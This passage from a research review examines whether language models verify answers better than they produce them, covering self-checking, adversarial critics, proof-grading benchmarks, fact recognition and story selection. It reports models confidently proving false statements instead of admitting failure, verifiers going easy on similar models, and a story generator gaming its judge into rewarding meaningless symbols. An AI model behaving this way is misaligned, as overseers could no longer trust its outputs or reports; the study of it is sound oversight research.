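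The sample may exaggerate how often the trained versions reject correct proofs, though. The team selected proofs partly by these versions' own scores and included many that had scored well without being accepted.

Training also made the versions' errors less alike. The version fine-tuned on examples accepted eight wrong proofs. The reinforcement-learning version rejected six of these, and the unchanged model rejected only two. Both trained versions accepted the same two wrong proofs, and all three versions gave those two full marks in all eight judgements. One had a minor formal error, but the other relied on a false claim about symmetry and received zero from the jury.

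Verifiers from other developers did not entirely remove the problem. On two of the IMO problems, both the system's own verifiers and the outside jury gave more credit than the official graders did. Moshkov and colleagues suggest that model-based verifiers share a blind spot.

### A critic that names one likely failure

A verifier that has to judge everything in a long text has a harder task than a critic that only has to find its weakest point. *RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic; Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to train a generator. An answer meets all its requirements only if it meets the one it is most likely to fail, so it's enough to check that one, provided the critic can find it.

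The generator and the critic are trained through a game. When the generator writes a biography, for example, the critic picks out a fact as likely to be wrong, and an external validator checks it against Wikipedia. The critic wins the point if the fact is wrong; otherwise the generator wins it. For programs, the critic proposes a test meant to make the code fail. Both models learn from the result, so the critic has to keep finding new weaknesses as the generator fixes old ones.

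In the biography task, the critic and generator started from the same model. With the openly available 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. The improvement was smaller on programming benchmarks, where one model's average score rose from 55.1 to 56.6.

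An overseer only has to check the disputed fact, as with a reported bug. But the Wikipedia check, not the critic, determines who was right, so the method needs a reliable source to settle each dispute.

### Where the new information comes from

Labels, tests and reference works can supply knowledge missing from the weights that the generator and verifier share. Suppose a model has learned the wrong year for a treaty, and training marks every answer with that year as wrong. The verifier will learn to reject the year, but only because the labels supplied the correction. A generator trained on the same labels might stop making the mistake, leaving the verifier with nothing to catch. A trained verifier therefore supports the argument that checking is easier than answering only if the labels help it more than they would help the generator.

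Cobbe and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this comparison. Using the same training problems, they fine-tuned a generator alone or fine-tuned it and also trained a verifier. With enough data, adding the verifier clearly helped. However, the verifier also learned from the generator's mistakes and could choose among 100 attempts at each test problem, while the generator alone learned only from correct solutions and had one attempt. Some of the verifier's advantage therefore came from extra feedback and computation.

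Wu and colleagues tested the game without outside information by replacing the validator's decisions with random ones, in a version that used a smaller model. The share of correct facts fell slightly, from 61.9% before training to 60.7% after it. With the real validator, it rose to 81.7%. The contest between generator and critic therefore did not improve accuracy without evidence about which facts were true.

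The real validator accounted for nearly all of the improvement in accuracy. When it was paired with an untrained critic, 82.5% of the generator's facts were correct, slightly more than with a trained critic. The generator achieved this partly by writing less. Its biographies contained about 18 correct facts on average, compared with 22 when the critic was also trained, so training the critic helped the generator stay informative.

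Comparing a verifier with its own untrained checkpoint measures the total effect of training. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes to judge proofs and tested them on 238 human-labelled proofs. The largest model judged 72.5% of the proofs correctly before training and 82.4% afterwards. The smallest improved from 71.6% to 76.8%.

Their training labels came from three other models. A proof entered the training data only if five judgements by these models agreed, and people then checked samples from each type of proof. The team discarded 12 of the 30 types they examined because the labels were too unreliable. In the types they kept, the labels matched human judgement 94.3% of the time on average.

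Two of the three labelling models were also tested, and each judged about 75% of the proofs correctly, well below the largest trained verifier. That verifier was therefore not limited to the accuracy of a single labelling model, perhaps because unanimous judgements are more reliable than individual ones. But other models had written most of the proofs, so although the result shows that training improves checking in general, it doesn't show that training helps a model catch its own errors.

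An improvement on problems the labels did not cover would be stronger evidence that training brings out an existing ability. Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers only on school problems from GSM8K and used them to choose among solutions to competition problems from MATH. The share of problems solved rose from 28% to 44.6%. The labels did not include the answers to these problems, so the verifiers must have learned something more general about checking. They may have learned to apply mathematics already in their weights, or picked up from the training reviews the habit of reworking each step.

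None of these experiments isolates the effect of sharing weights with the generator. That would require comparing two verifiers of similar skill, one from the generator's checkpoint and one from another model family, trained on the same labels and tested on the generator's natural errors. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of trained Gemma models with an untrained Gemini changes both the training and the model. In Moshkov and colleagues' system, the fine-tuning examples came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so even a verifier built from the generator's own checkpoint had learned from another developer's model.

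The last two rounds of DeepSeekMath-V2 come closest in this work to removing outside labels, because the model's own repeated checks replaced the expert grades. Any improvement in the verifier during those rounds would have come from additional computation. But the verifier and meta-verifier had already learned from expert grades in earlier rounds. The competition results are also for the finished model, so they don't show how much the automated rounds contributed.

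## Checking in mathematics and logic

Mathematics and logic should suit the argument best, because answers are clearly right or wrong and many mistakes break a stated rule. The verifiers in the last section had been trained on labelled answers. Lu and colleagues tested what models can do without that training, using 37 openly available models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters as both generators and verifiers.

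The models worked on nine benchmarks. Three contained computer-generated puzzles: 3-SAT, Sudoku and matrix multiplication. Two contained mathematics problems: GSM8K and AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The other four tested knowledge of everyday facts, science and social science. The verifier's prompt presented each answer as a student's work and did not identify it as the model's own. The verifier reasoned in writing before giving a verdict.

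Lu and colleagues measured success by verifier gain and tested whether it predicted actual improvement. For 144 pairs of models, the generator kept answering until the verifier accepted an answer or ten attempts had passed. Pairs with a higher gain improved more.

### Which tasks gained most

Gains were larger on Sudoku, 3-SAT, GSM8K and AIME than on matrix multiplication and the knowledge tests. But when models judged their own answers, the gains were small on every task.

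For the knowledge tests, Lu and colleagues explain that checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. A model that does not know which of four compounds is the strongest acid has little basis for judging its own choice. For Sudoku and 3-SAT, they give the usual reason from complexity theory, that large puzzles are far harder to solve than to check.

That second explanation is weaker than it seems, because the puzzles were small. The 3-SAT puzzles had at most eight variables and eight clauses. A random assignment satisfies a typical clause seven times out of eight, so it satisfies eight such clauses about a third of the time. The Sudoku grids had only 12 of their 81 cells empty, and a solver can fill most of those by looking at a single row, column or box. Neither puzzle required much search. The gains probably came more from explicit rules, which make slips easy to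 spot. Much larger puzzles would better test whether models benefit from the difference between searching and checking.

### Checking a matrix product

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. To find one entry in the product of two matrices, you multiply the numbers in a row of the first by the matching numbers in a column of the second and add the results. The experiment used four-by-four matrices, so the product had 16 entries and each took four multiplications, 64 in all.

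A verifier that checks the product entry by entry has to do the same 64 multiplications as the solver. In Sudoku, a repeated digit in a row reveals a mistake, but a wrong entry in a matrix looks no different from a correct one. As with redoing a sum, the second pass can catch random slips but can also introduce new ones. Lu and colleagues therefore say that checking a matrix product has no shortcut like the one for Sudoku.

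A shortcut does exist, however. Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, published it in 1977. To test whether C is the product of A and B:

1. Pick a random column r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two final columns differ.

The columns always agree if C is right, and differ with a probability of at least one half if C is wrong. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a model has written 52 instead of 50. With r = (0, 1), step 2 gives (22, 50) and step 3 gives (22, 52), which shows that there is a mistake in the second row. With r = (1, 0), both steps give (19, 43), so the check misses the mistake. Each further random column at least halves the chance of missing it.

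The models' instructions did not mention this test, and it would hardly have helped them. Because r contains only zeros and ones, only applying A requires multiplications, 16 per round for a four-by-four matrix. Five rounds reduce the chance of missing an error to at most 1 in 32, but they take 80 multiplications, more than redoing the whole calculation. For thousand-by-thousand matrices, five rounds take five million multiplications, while the standard method takes a billion. How much easier a product is to check than to compute therefore depends on the size of the matrices and on whether the verifier knows the test.

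### Verifiers from inside and outside the family

Lu and colleagues compared models judging their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. Gains were smallest when models judged themselves and largest when they judged other families. Models that were better at answering also gave more accurate verdicts overall. However, the better models accepted a larger share of wrong answers when judging themselves or their own family, and a slightly smaller share when judging other families.

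The pattern was clearest in the two strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. Their models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, while models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families gained a little.

Part of this difference may come from the strength of the generators. A strong model that judges itself faces a strong generator, but when it judges other families it also faces many weak ones, which make more errors for it to catch. If a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy from 50% to 75% for a generator that is right half the time, but only from 90% to about 96% for one that is right 90% of the time. Strong generators may also make subtler mistakes, which the verifier would accept more often. A cleaner comparison would take answers from a single generator and have both that generator and an equally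 skilled outside model judge them.

The family labels also do not quite match which models share weights. Lu and colleagues count a base model (one with only general pre-training) and its post-trained version as two families, and their DeepSeek family consists of Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the output of its own R1 model. Some cross-family pairs are therefore same-model critique, in the sense that both models come from the same checkpoint. If shared weights make a verifier lenient, including these pairs would make the advantage of using an unrelated verifier look smaller than it is.

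Lu and colleagues measured resemblance more directly by converting the solutions of 12 models into lists of numbers that represent their content, then comparing each pair of models. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators that were more similar to them, both in the 24 pairs within families and in the 108 pairs across them. Across families, gain also fell as similarity rose. A second measure, based on the probability the verifier assigned to the generator's text, gave results in the same direction.

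Lu and colleagues conclude that verifiers favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. The correlation between similarity and approval could also arise because two models that have learned the same falsehood make the same mistake and so write similar solutions. Rewording an answer might help against a preference for familiar reasoning, but a shared falsehood calls for a verifier that has not learned it.

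### Checks within the answer

Reasoning training rewards a model for reaching right answers after working through a problem at length. Lu and colleagues studied its effect on verification by comparing the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with their base versions. The training improved answer accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. When the models judged their own answers, they rejected fewer right ones than before but accepted more wrong ones, and the gain from checking fell. When they judged answers from other model families, the gain rose, especially for Qwen3. The training therefore seems to have made the models better at checking in general while making a separate check of their own work less useful.

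Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check themselves while answering. They searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

An invented example shows how this could produce all of the results. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 first drafts are right. Of the 40 errors, the model recognises 20 whenever it checks and never recognises the other 20. If it submits its drafts unchecked, a separate check removes 20 wrong answers, so 60 of the 80 accepted answers (75%) are right. The false acceptance rate is 50% and the gain is 15 points. If the model instead finds and repairs those 20 errors while answering, 80 of its 100 answers are right. A separate check then accepts all 100, so the false acceptance rate is 100% and the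 gain is zero. The model is as good at checking as before, but the benefit is already included in the accuracy of its answers.

A second pass would help if the model had missed the remaining errors by chance. If it had an even chance of noticing each one on a second pass, it would catch 10 of the 20, for a gain of about 9 points. The tiny gains for Qwen3 and DeepSeek suggest that these models consistently miss most of the errors left in their answers. The same could be true of Claude Opus 4.7, which gained nothing from reviewing its own programs.

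The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since "wait" can appear in an answer without any real check, and a long answer has more chances to include one of the phrases. The four families also differ in many ways other than how often they check themselves. A stronger test would be to stop a reasoning model from checking while it answers, then measure whether a separate check helps again.

A check within the answer makes errors rarer, but it doesn't fully replace a critic for an overseer, because the final answer may not show which steps the model flagged as doubtful.

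### Proofs by frontier models

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested self-checking on much harder mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 80 recent competition problems, most of which had no short final answer to compare with a key. This gave 200 usable solutions with 1,860 steps. Specialists spent more than 500 hours grading the steps, and marked a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked justification or relied on an earlier wrong step. They judged 58% of the steps right.

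On all but a few problems, the three models judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they produced correct steps. Pandit and colleagues take this as some evidence that checking a solution is easier than producing it.

This is the comparison of accuracies that can mislead. Whether it does so here depends on how often the steps were right. In terms of p, t and f, the share of verdicts that are right is pt + (1 − p)(1 − f). It exceeds p when

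(1 − p)(1 − f) > p(1 − t).

If at least half of the steps are right, p is at least 1 − p. The inequality then holds only if 1 − f is greater than 1 − t, which means t is greater than f and the gain is positive. If fewer than half are right, the inequality can hold without a positive gain. Each of the three models got more than half of its steps right, so if its verdicts were more accurate than its steps overall, its gain on its own steps must have been positive.

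Pandit and colleagues plot how the models judged their own steps but print few of the numbers, so the paper does not give the exact gain from self-checking. It also does not give a generation–verification gap, because each model wrote only one solution to each problem.

A positive gain can also be very small. Llama 3.3 judged the same steps but wrote none of them. It accepted 98% of the correct steps and 90% of the incorrect ones. About 61% of its verdicts were correct, compared with 58% of the steps, but its gain was only about 2 points.

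Whole solutions are a better unit for oversight, because one wrong step can ruin a proof. The published rates imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were entirely correct. From this we can calculate the gains for all three generators' solutions combined. In the first three rows, the verifier itself generated about a third of these solutions.

| Verifier | Right solutions accepted | Flawed solutions accepted | Accepted solutions that were right | Gain | Flawed solutions in which it found the first error |
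|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36 of 42 | 10 of 158 | 78% | 57 points | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 of 42 | 15 of 158 | 69% | 48 points | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 of 42 | 65 of 158 | 39% | 18 points | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41 of 42 | 132 of 158 | 24% | 3 points | 4% |

GPT-5's gain of 57 points is large, and nobody had planted the errors. But the last column shows that the verifiers were much worse at locating errors than at rejecting flawed solutions. GPT-5 rejected 94% of the flawed solutions but correctly identified the first wrong step in only 68%. In the other solutions it rejected, it either objected to a sound step or missed the original mistake and objected to something later, so an overseer who followed its objections would have started in the wrong place.

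The combined figures may hide differences between how a model checks its own solutions and how it checks those of others. Gemini accepted 93% of the right steps in its own solutions and 85% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in anyone else's. GPT-5 also caught the smallest share in Gemini's solutions, so the reason may be that Gemini's mistakes are harder to spot, not that Gemini is lenient towards itself.

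Pandit and colleagues suggest that verifiers may not need to be as capable as the generators they check, but their other results give reason to doubt this. Among the models they prompted to act as verifiers, the weaker ones accepted nearly every step, and the verifiers' ranking roughly matched how well the models solve hard problems. Some of the missed errors were gaps in the reasoning. One solution generated by Gemini included the claim that an equation held for every input but a proof for only one, and an open model from ByteDance accepted the step. Catching such a gap requires recognising what a full proof would need, which is also part of writing one.

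Pandit and colleagues also tested what helps a verifier most. When OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B reasoned for longer about the steps, its balanced score for telling right steps from wrong ones rose from about 60 to 71 out of 100. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick reviews made almost no difference. Voting should have removed many of the mistakes if they were mostly random, so the model seems to have repeated the same misjudgements until it reasoned for longer.

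### Grading proofs in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated Lu and colleagues' comparison using 2026 frontier models, but some newer tests cover parts of it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the team behind the MathArena tests at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, had three models grade proofs, including their own, from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The team then reviewed every grade by hand.

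| Writer of the proofs | Score after human review | Score from Gemini 3.1 Pro | Score from Claude Opus 4.6 | Score from GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% | 47.0% |

Gemini and Claude both overrated their own proofs by 11 to 12 points, but Gemini overrated Claude's proofs by even more, and Claude also overrated Gemini's. GPT-5.4 graded all three sets accurately, though its own proofs contained few errors to miss. The results therefore show differences in grading skill more clearly than any leniency towards a model's own work. Grading errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average score, so these averages do not give a false acceptance rate.

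The graders could run code, and each had a detailed marking scheme that the team had based on reference solutions and revised by hand. A critic in real use would usually have no such scheme. The human reviewers worked after the automated grading, so it may have influenced them.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 olympiad and had models grade each one out of seven. Two human experts scored 0.76 for agreement with each other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. No model scored above 0.53 against the experts when it had only the problem and the solution. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, the models did better on average but stayed below 0.70. Ospanov and colleagues say grading without a reference is hard because the grader must first work out a correct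 solution. Where that is so, a model has to answer the problem as part of checking someone else's solution to it.

These results do not show how models treat their own mistakes, because the errors were planted. Agreeing on partial credit is also harder than deciding whether a proof is sound, so the scores may understate how useful the models would be as critics.

Another test in *Beyond Benchmarks* shows how unreliable a model's checks on its own reasoning can be while it is answering. The team altered results from recent research papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. A model passed if it recognised that the statement was false or admitted that it had no proof. GPT-5.4, which had scored 95% on the olympiad, passed 38% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed less than 5% of the time. Every proof of a false statement contains an error, so in each failure the model had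 either missed an error in its own reasoning or not reported it. The later GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time.

Developers of systems for research mathematics often respond by separating the generator from the verifier. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes one such system, Rethlas, whose generator retains its earlier attempts while its verifier starts afresh with each proof. The verifier receives the proof and its references but not the reasoning that led to them, because that reasoning might distract it. *QED* (2026) also separates the roles, because a verifier that shared the generator's context produced circular reasoning. In one of its tests, GPT-5.5 wrote 214 candidate proofs and a verifier in the same configuration accepted 17. The verifier was strict, but its acceptance rate does not show whether those 17 proofs were correct or how many sound proofs it rejected.

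Another response is to change the verifier's task. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) proposes that a model try to write out every detail an informal proof omits, rather than look for flaws, and treat any step it cannot expand as suspect. This may expose subtle errors that an ordinary reading would miss, but it requires the verifier to write a longer proof than the one it is checking. Reliably checking research mathematics may then take as much work as producing the answer.

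## Checking facts and open-ended writing

A verifier can check a mathematical proof largely from the proof itself, but if it cannot look anything up, it has to check a statement such as "this drug cures that disease" against what its weights contain. Lu and colleagues gave this reason for the small gains they found on knowledge tests. But a model may recognise a fact it cannot recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught models new facts and tracked both recognition and recall to find out when this happens.

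### Recognising before recalling

Researchers can rarely tell how often a real fact appeared in a model's training data, so the team invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. Each fact came with ten differently worded sentences. The team fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences, using a smaller and a larger model from each of the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families.

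After each pass through the sentences, the team tested the models with questions that were not in the training data. To test generation, they asked what cures the disease. To test verification, they proposed Hoibalbali as the answer and asked whether it was correct. Models tend to agree with whatever a prompt suggests, so the team also asked whether the answer was incorrect.

All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. For a time, their verdicts were well above chance, but they could produce almost none of the answers. The gap usually shrank with more training, though one of the smaller models, Phi-4 Mini, never closed it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that verification is easier partly because a verdict is a choice between two words, while an answer is a sequence of tokens that must all be right.

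When the team then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences, their ability to generate the invented facts collapsed. Their ability to verify those facts declined more slowly and then levelled off, ending higher in the larger models and in those that had spent longer learning the facts.

In a third experiment, the team rewrote the sentences to give each question a new answer. The models switched to the new answer when asked to generate, but as verifiers they accepted both the new and old answers. The new sentences didn't say that the old answer was wrong, and real texts often don't either. For example, an article about a new finance minister may never say that her predecessor has left the post. This problem is less serious when a model reviews its own answer, which will be the new one, than when it reviews a document containing the old one.

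These experiments support the idea that a model can recognise what it cannot recall. They are weaker evidence that it can reject its own mistakes. The false statements described in the appendix pair a real question with an invented answer, such as Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria. A model can reject such a statement because it has never seen the question and answer together. But when a model criticises its own work, it has to reject answers that its own weights made seem plausible. The experiments did not test this, because they did not teach the models any false beliefs.

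### Share prices, basketball and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues conclude that verification needs less exposure to a fact than generation does. This produces three regimes:

1. With very little exposure, the model can neither generate the fact nor verify it.
2. With more exposure, it can verify the fact but not reliably generate it.
3. With plenty of exposure, it can do both.

Checking its own factual answers can therefore help a model mainly in the middle regime. In the first regime, the generator makes many errors but the verifier cannot identify them. In the third, few errors remain.

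To see whether commercial models follow the same pattern, the team asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models and Google's Gemini 3 models about events from 2002 to 2024. They expected daily closing values of the S&P 500 share index to appear most often in training data, followed by NBA basketball scores and then winning Mega Millions lottery numbers. For each event, they asked the model for the value and had it judge both the true value and an altered one. The alterations were fairly small, at up to 2% for the index, 1 to 10 points for a basketball score, and two of the five main numbers for the lottery.

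The results broadly followed the three regimes. The models did better on recent events than on old ones. They reached the third regime earliest for share prices and never fully reached it for lottery numbers. The table gives averages over the three sets of questions.

| Model | Own answers that were right | True statements accepted (t) | Altered statements accepted (f) | t − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
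| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 17% | 65 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 25% | 64 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 44% | 34 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 36% | 46 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 46% | 25 points |

The smallest model, GPT-5.4 nano, got none of the answers right, and its verdicts were no better than guesses. It declined to answer many of the questions that asked for a value, but no model ever declined to give a verdict. A model that admits it does not know an answer may therefore still approve a proposed answer.

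Some verdicts depended more on a guess about the question's purpose than on the event. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the numbers from a 2002 lottery draw, it wrote that it had no database to consult, then accepted them on the grounds that statements in such prompts are often accurate. In another response, it concluded that the numbers were probably a fabricated test.

Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium did not help it recall facts, and its share of right answers stayed at 45%. When it checked statements, it accepted more true ones (90% instead of 82%), but also slightly more altered ones (39% instead of 36%). A model can find a mistake in a calculation by reasoning for longer, but it cannot recover a fact, such as a basketball score, that its weights do not contain.

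For NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of true ones and 12% of altered ones. If it judged its own answers at the same rates, 87% of the accepted answers would be right, a verifier gain of 37 points. But the researchers altered the scores at random, while the model's own wrong scores were plausible enough for it to generate. If it accepted half of those, the gain would be about 12 points, and at 80% there would be no gain. Davidson and colleagues define a version of the gap for a model's own answers, but leave methods such as best-of-N selection to future work.

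A second developer's model would also miss some errors. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same altered basketball score 17% of the time, about 2.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Part of this overlap may occur because some games receive little coverage anywhere, leaving both models without the same information.

### Why an earlier test found no gap

*Mind the Gap*, by Song, Zhang and colleagues, reported no gap for Qwen2 models on Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. Davidson and colleagues think this is because such facts are well covered, which puts them in the third regime, where models can both generate and verify them.

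That would explain the result for questions the models answered correctly, but not why they could not use verification to remove their errors. Some of those errors may have concerned facts in the first regime, where a model can neither answer nor check. A set of questions that mixes thoroughly learned facts with facts the model never learned would show little or no gap, even though exposure varies widely across the set.

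The two experiments also measured different things. Song and colleagues had each model select among its own answers, while Davidson and colleagues supplied the answers. A model that accepts its own false beliefs might still reject wrong answers a researcher picked at random. Both results could therefore be correct, and the *Mind the Gap* result would be the better guide to how well a model can criticise its own work. Having the models in the newer study judge their own wrong scores and prices would help to test this explanation.

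### A verdict compared with the answer's probability

The probabilities a model assigns to an answer already give some indication of how likely it is to be right. A model's verdict on its own work is worth the extra computation only if it gives the overseer more information than these probabilities do. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared the two in five small open models, using multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception.

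The test had three steps:

1. The model scored every option by the probability of its words, averaged over the tokens (on a logarithmic scale) so that long options were not at a disadvantage. The option with the highest score became its answer.
2. A new prompt showed the same model the question and this answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The model's confidence was the probability of "True" as opposed to "False".
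3. Phalod compared this confidence with the average score from step 1 and with the total probability of the option's words, which needs no second prompt.

The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would achieve 50%.

| Model | Science: average score | Science: total probability | Science: own verdict | Misconceptions: average score | Misconceptions: total probability | Misconceptions: own verdict |
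|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.5% | 75.3% | 88.6% | 59.3% | 74.2% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55.7% | 69.3% | 76.5% | 61.1% | 63.4% | 54.8% |
| Phi-2 | 54.7% | 69.3% | 75.9% | 59.0% | 65.9% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 51.1% | 53.3% | 46.3% | 61.4% | 57.8% | 49.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 48.4% | 53.7% | 52.5% | 56.2% | 50.3% | 36.3% |

On the science questions, the verdicts of three of the five models separated right answers from wrong ones much better than chance, and better than either probability score did. On the misconceptions, total probability did this better than the verdicts for all five models. TinyLlama's verdicts usually showed more confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones, so an overseer who relied on them would have tended to check the wrong answers last.

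The same difference appears when the model answers only the half of the questions it is most confident about. When Qwen2.5-7B used its own verdict to choose the science questions, 12% of its answers were wrong, compared with 15% when it used total probability. On the misconceptions, 35% were wrong when it used its verdict and 26% when it used total probability.

We would expect this pattern if a model can detect its slips but not its false beliefs. Phalod calls that an interpretation, not a demonstrated mechanism, because the two sets of questions differ in many other ways. The wording of the prompt also mattered. When the prompt presented the task as an audit, the figure for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the misconceptions rose from 54.8% to 62.0%.

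The method may also exaggerate how well the verdicts work on science questions. The models never wrote an answer. Instead, the option with the highest average score was taken as the answer. A model that would have chosen differently if asked directly could easily reject that option, and its verdict would then correct a poor method of choosing rather than an error the model would have made. Choosing by total probability also sometimes gave different answers from the ones the verdicts judged.

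The experiment has only one answer per question, so it cannot measure the generation–verification gap, and a score could do well in the table just by detecting which questions are hard.

### Choosing between stories

Because a story has no single correct answer, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap by quality instead of correctness and measures it with best-of-N selection. The model compared every pair of its N stories and kept the one that won most often. GPT-5.2 then judged whether the selected story was better than a single sampled story.

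With two openly available Qwen3 models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, GPT-5.2 preferred the selected story more than half the time, even when the Qwen3 model had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the bigger model at every number tested. But comparing all pairs soon takes a lot of computation, since eight stories require 28 comparisons and 100 require 4,950.

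For a choice between two responses, Motwani and colleagues show that the gap is a product of two factors:

gap = μ × ν,

where μ is the average difference in quality between two responses to the same prompt. The judge's skill, ν, is the probability that it picks the better response, minus one half, with larger differences in quality counting for more. If two stories differ by 10 points out of 100 on average, and the model picks the better one 70% of the time whatever the difference, the gap is 10 × 0.2 = 2 points.

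For answers that are either right or wrong, the product reduces to the earlier formula, p(1 − p)(t − f). With stories, the gap can also disappear because a model keeps writing the same kind of story, so there is no better one for it to pick. If the judge tends to prefer the worse story, the gap is negative.

The main weakness of this test is that it used GPT-5.2's judgments as the measure of quality. If GPT-5.2 and the Qwen models both favour elaborate imagery, for instance, the selected stories will score well even if readers do not prefer them. Another of the team's experiments had human participants, but they did not compare selected stories with random ones.

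In that experiment, the team used the model's judgements to train it. A frozen copy of the original 4-billion-parameter model compared pairs of stories on one criterion at a time, such as whether the plot was coherent, and the stories that won most comparisons earned the highest reward. The team added another criterion every 100 steps, up to a total of 13. Three professional annotators then each compared 500 stories from the trained model with stories from the original. They preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random.

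A model's judgements of its own writing can therefore be good enough to improve that writing in ways people notice. But the researchers, not the model, wrote the criteria for those judgements. The measured improvement also depended on the judge and on how the stories were scored. On one set of prompts, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories in 69% of comparisons and Claude 4.5 Opus in 59%. When Claude scored the stories separately instead of comparing them, the trained model did slightly worse than the original, with 40.0 out of 100 compared with 40.8.

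Training also showed the limits of the judgements. When the team trained a model on a single criterion for 200 steps, its stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell. Training on a fixed list of criteria, with an absolute score for each story, steadily raised the reward but did not consistently improve quality, and some of the stories contained strings of meaningless symbols. A judge that can choose the better of two ordinary stories may still give high marks to a bad one once training has adapted the model to the judge's weaknesses.

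### When generation seemed to outrun understanding

An older result appears to contradict the whole argument. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of language tasks, including summarisation, dialogue and common-sense questions. The models wrote responses, which human raters judged, and also picked the right response from a list. On ten of the 13 sets, at least one model was better than people at writing responses but worse at picking the right one. This was true of both models on seven sets.

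The models had most difficulty when the wrong options were subtle. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of a news article when the other summaries were about something else, but only 19% of the time when the other summaries contained less obvious mistakes. People were consistently accurate. This also matters for the tests of facts and stories, because a verifier that rejects random alternatives may do much worse with a competent generator's almost correct answers.

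West and colleagues also asked models questions about text the models had just written. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house before one of them draws the final plan. When asked how many designs the story mentions, it answered only one. The models often made errors like this, and people who read the same texts answered more accurately.

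These results do not show that the models were worse at checking than at generating. West and colleagues define the paradox as a model understanding less than a person who writes equally well. A model could fall short of that standard and still improve its answers by checking them. The two scores are also hard to compare, because raters accepted any suitable response, whereas the choice test had one right option.

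*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) followed this up by testing four models on questions from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. The models did worse at evaluating answers than at answering. A verifier that is less accurate than the generator can still be useful, though. Suppose a generator is right 80% of the time, and its verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Only 78% of the verdicts are correct, but 91% of the accepted answers are right, 11 points more than without the check.

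Oh and colleagues also found models that correctly evaluated answers on matters where they lacked competence. The researchers see this as a reason to distrust the evaluations, since the model may have reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. In some cases, the model could also have recognised a fact it was unable to recall, as Davidson and colleagues observed with their invented facts.

Both studies predate today's reasoning models. The newer tests of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 cover short factual questions, and the verdicts of all but the smallest model were informative. It is unclear whether current models still misread their own stories or fail to pick out a subtly wrong summary. Davidson and colleagues caution that these tasks may depend on different mechanisms from recalling and recognising facts.

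### Advice and research proposals

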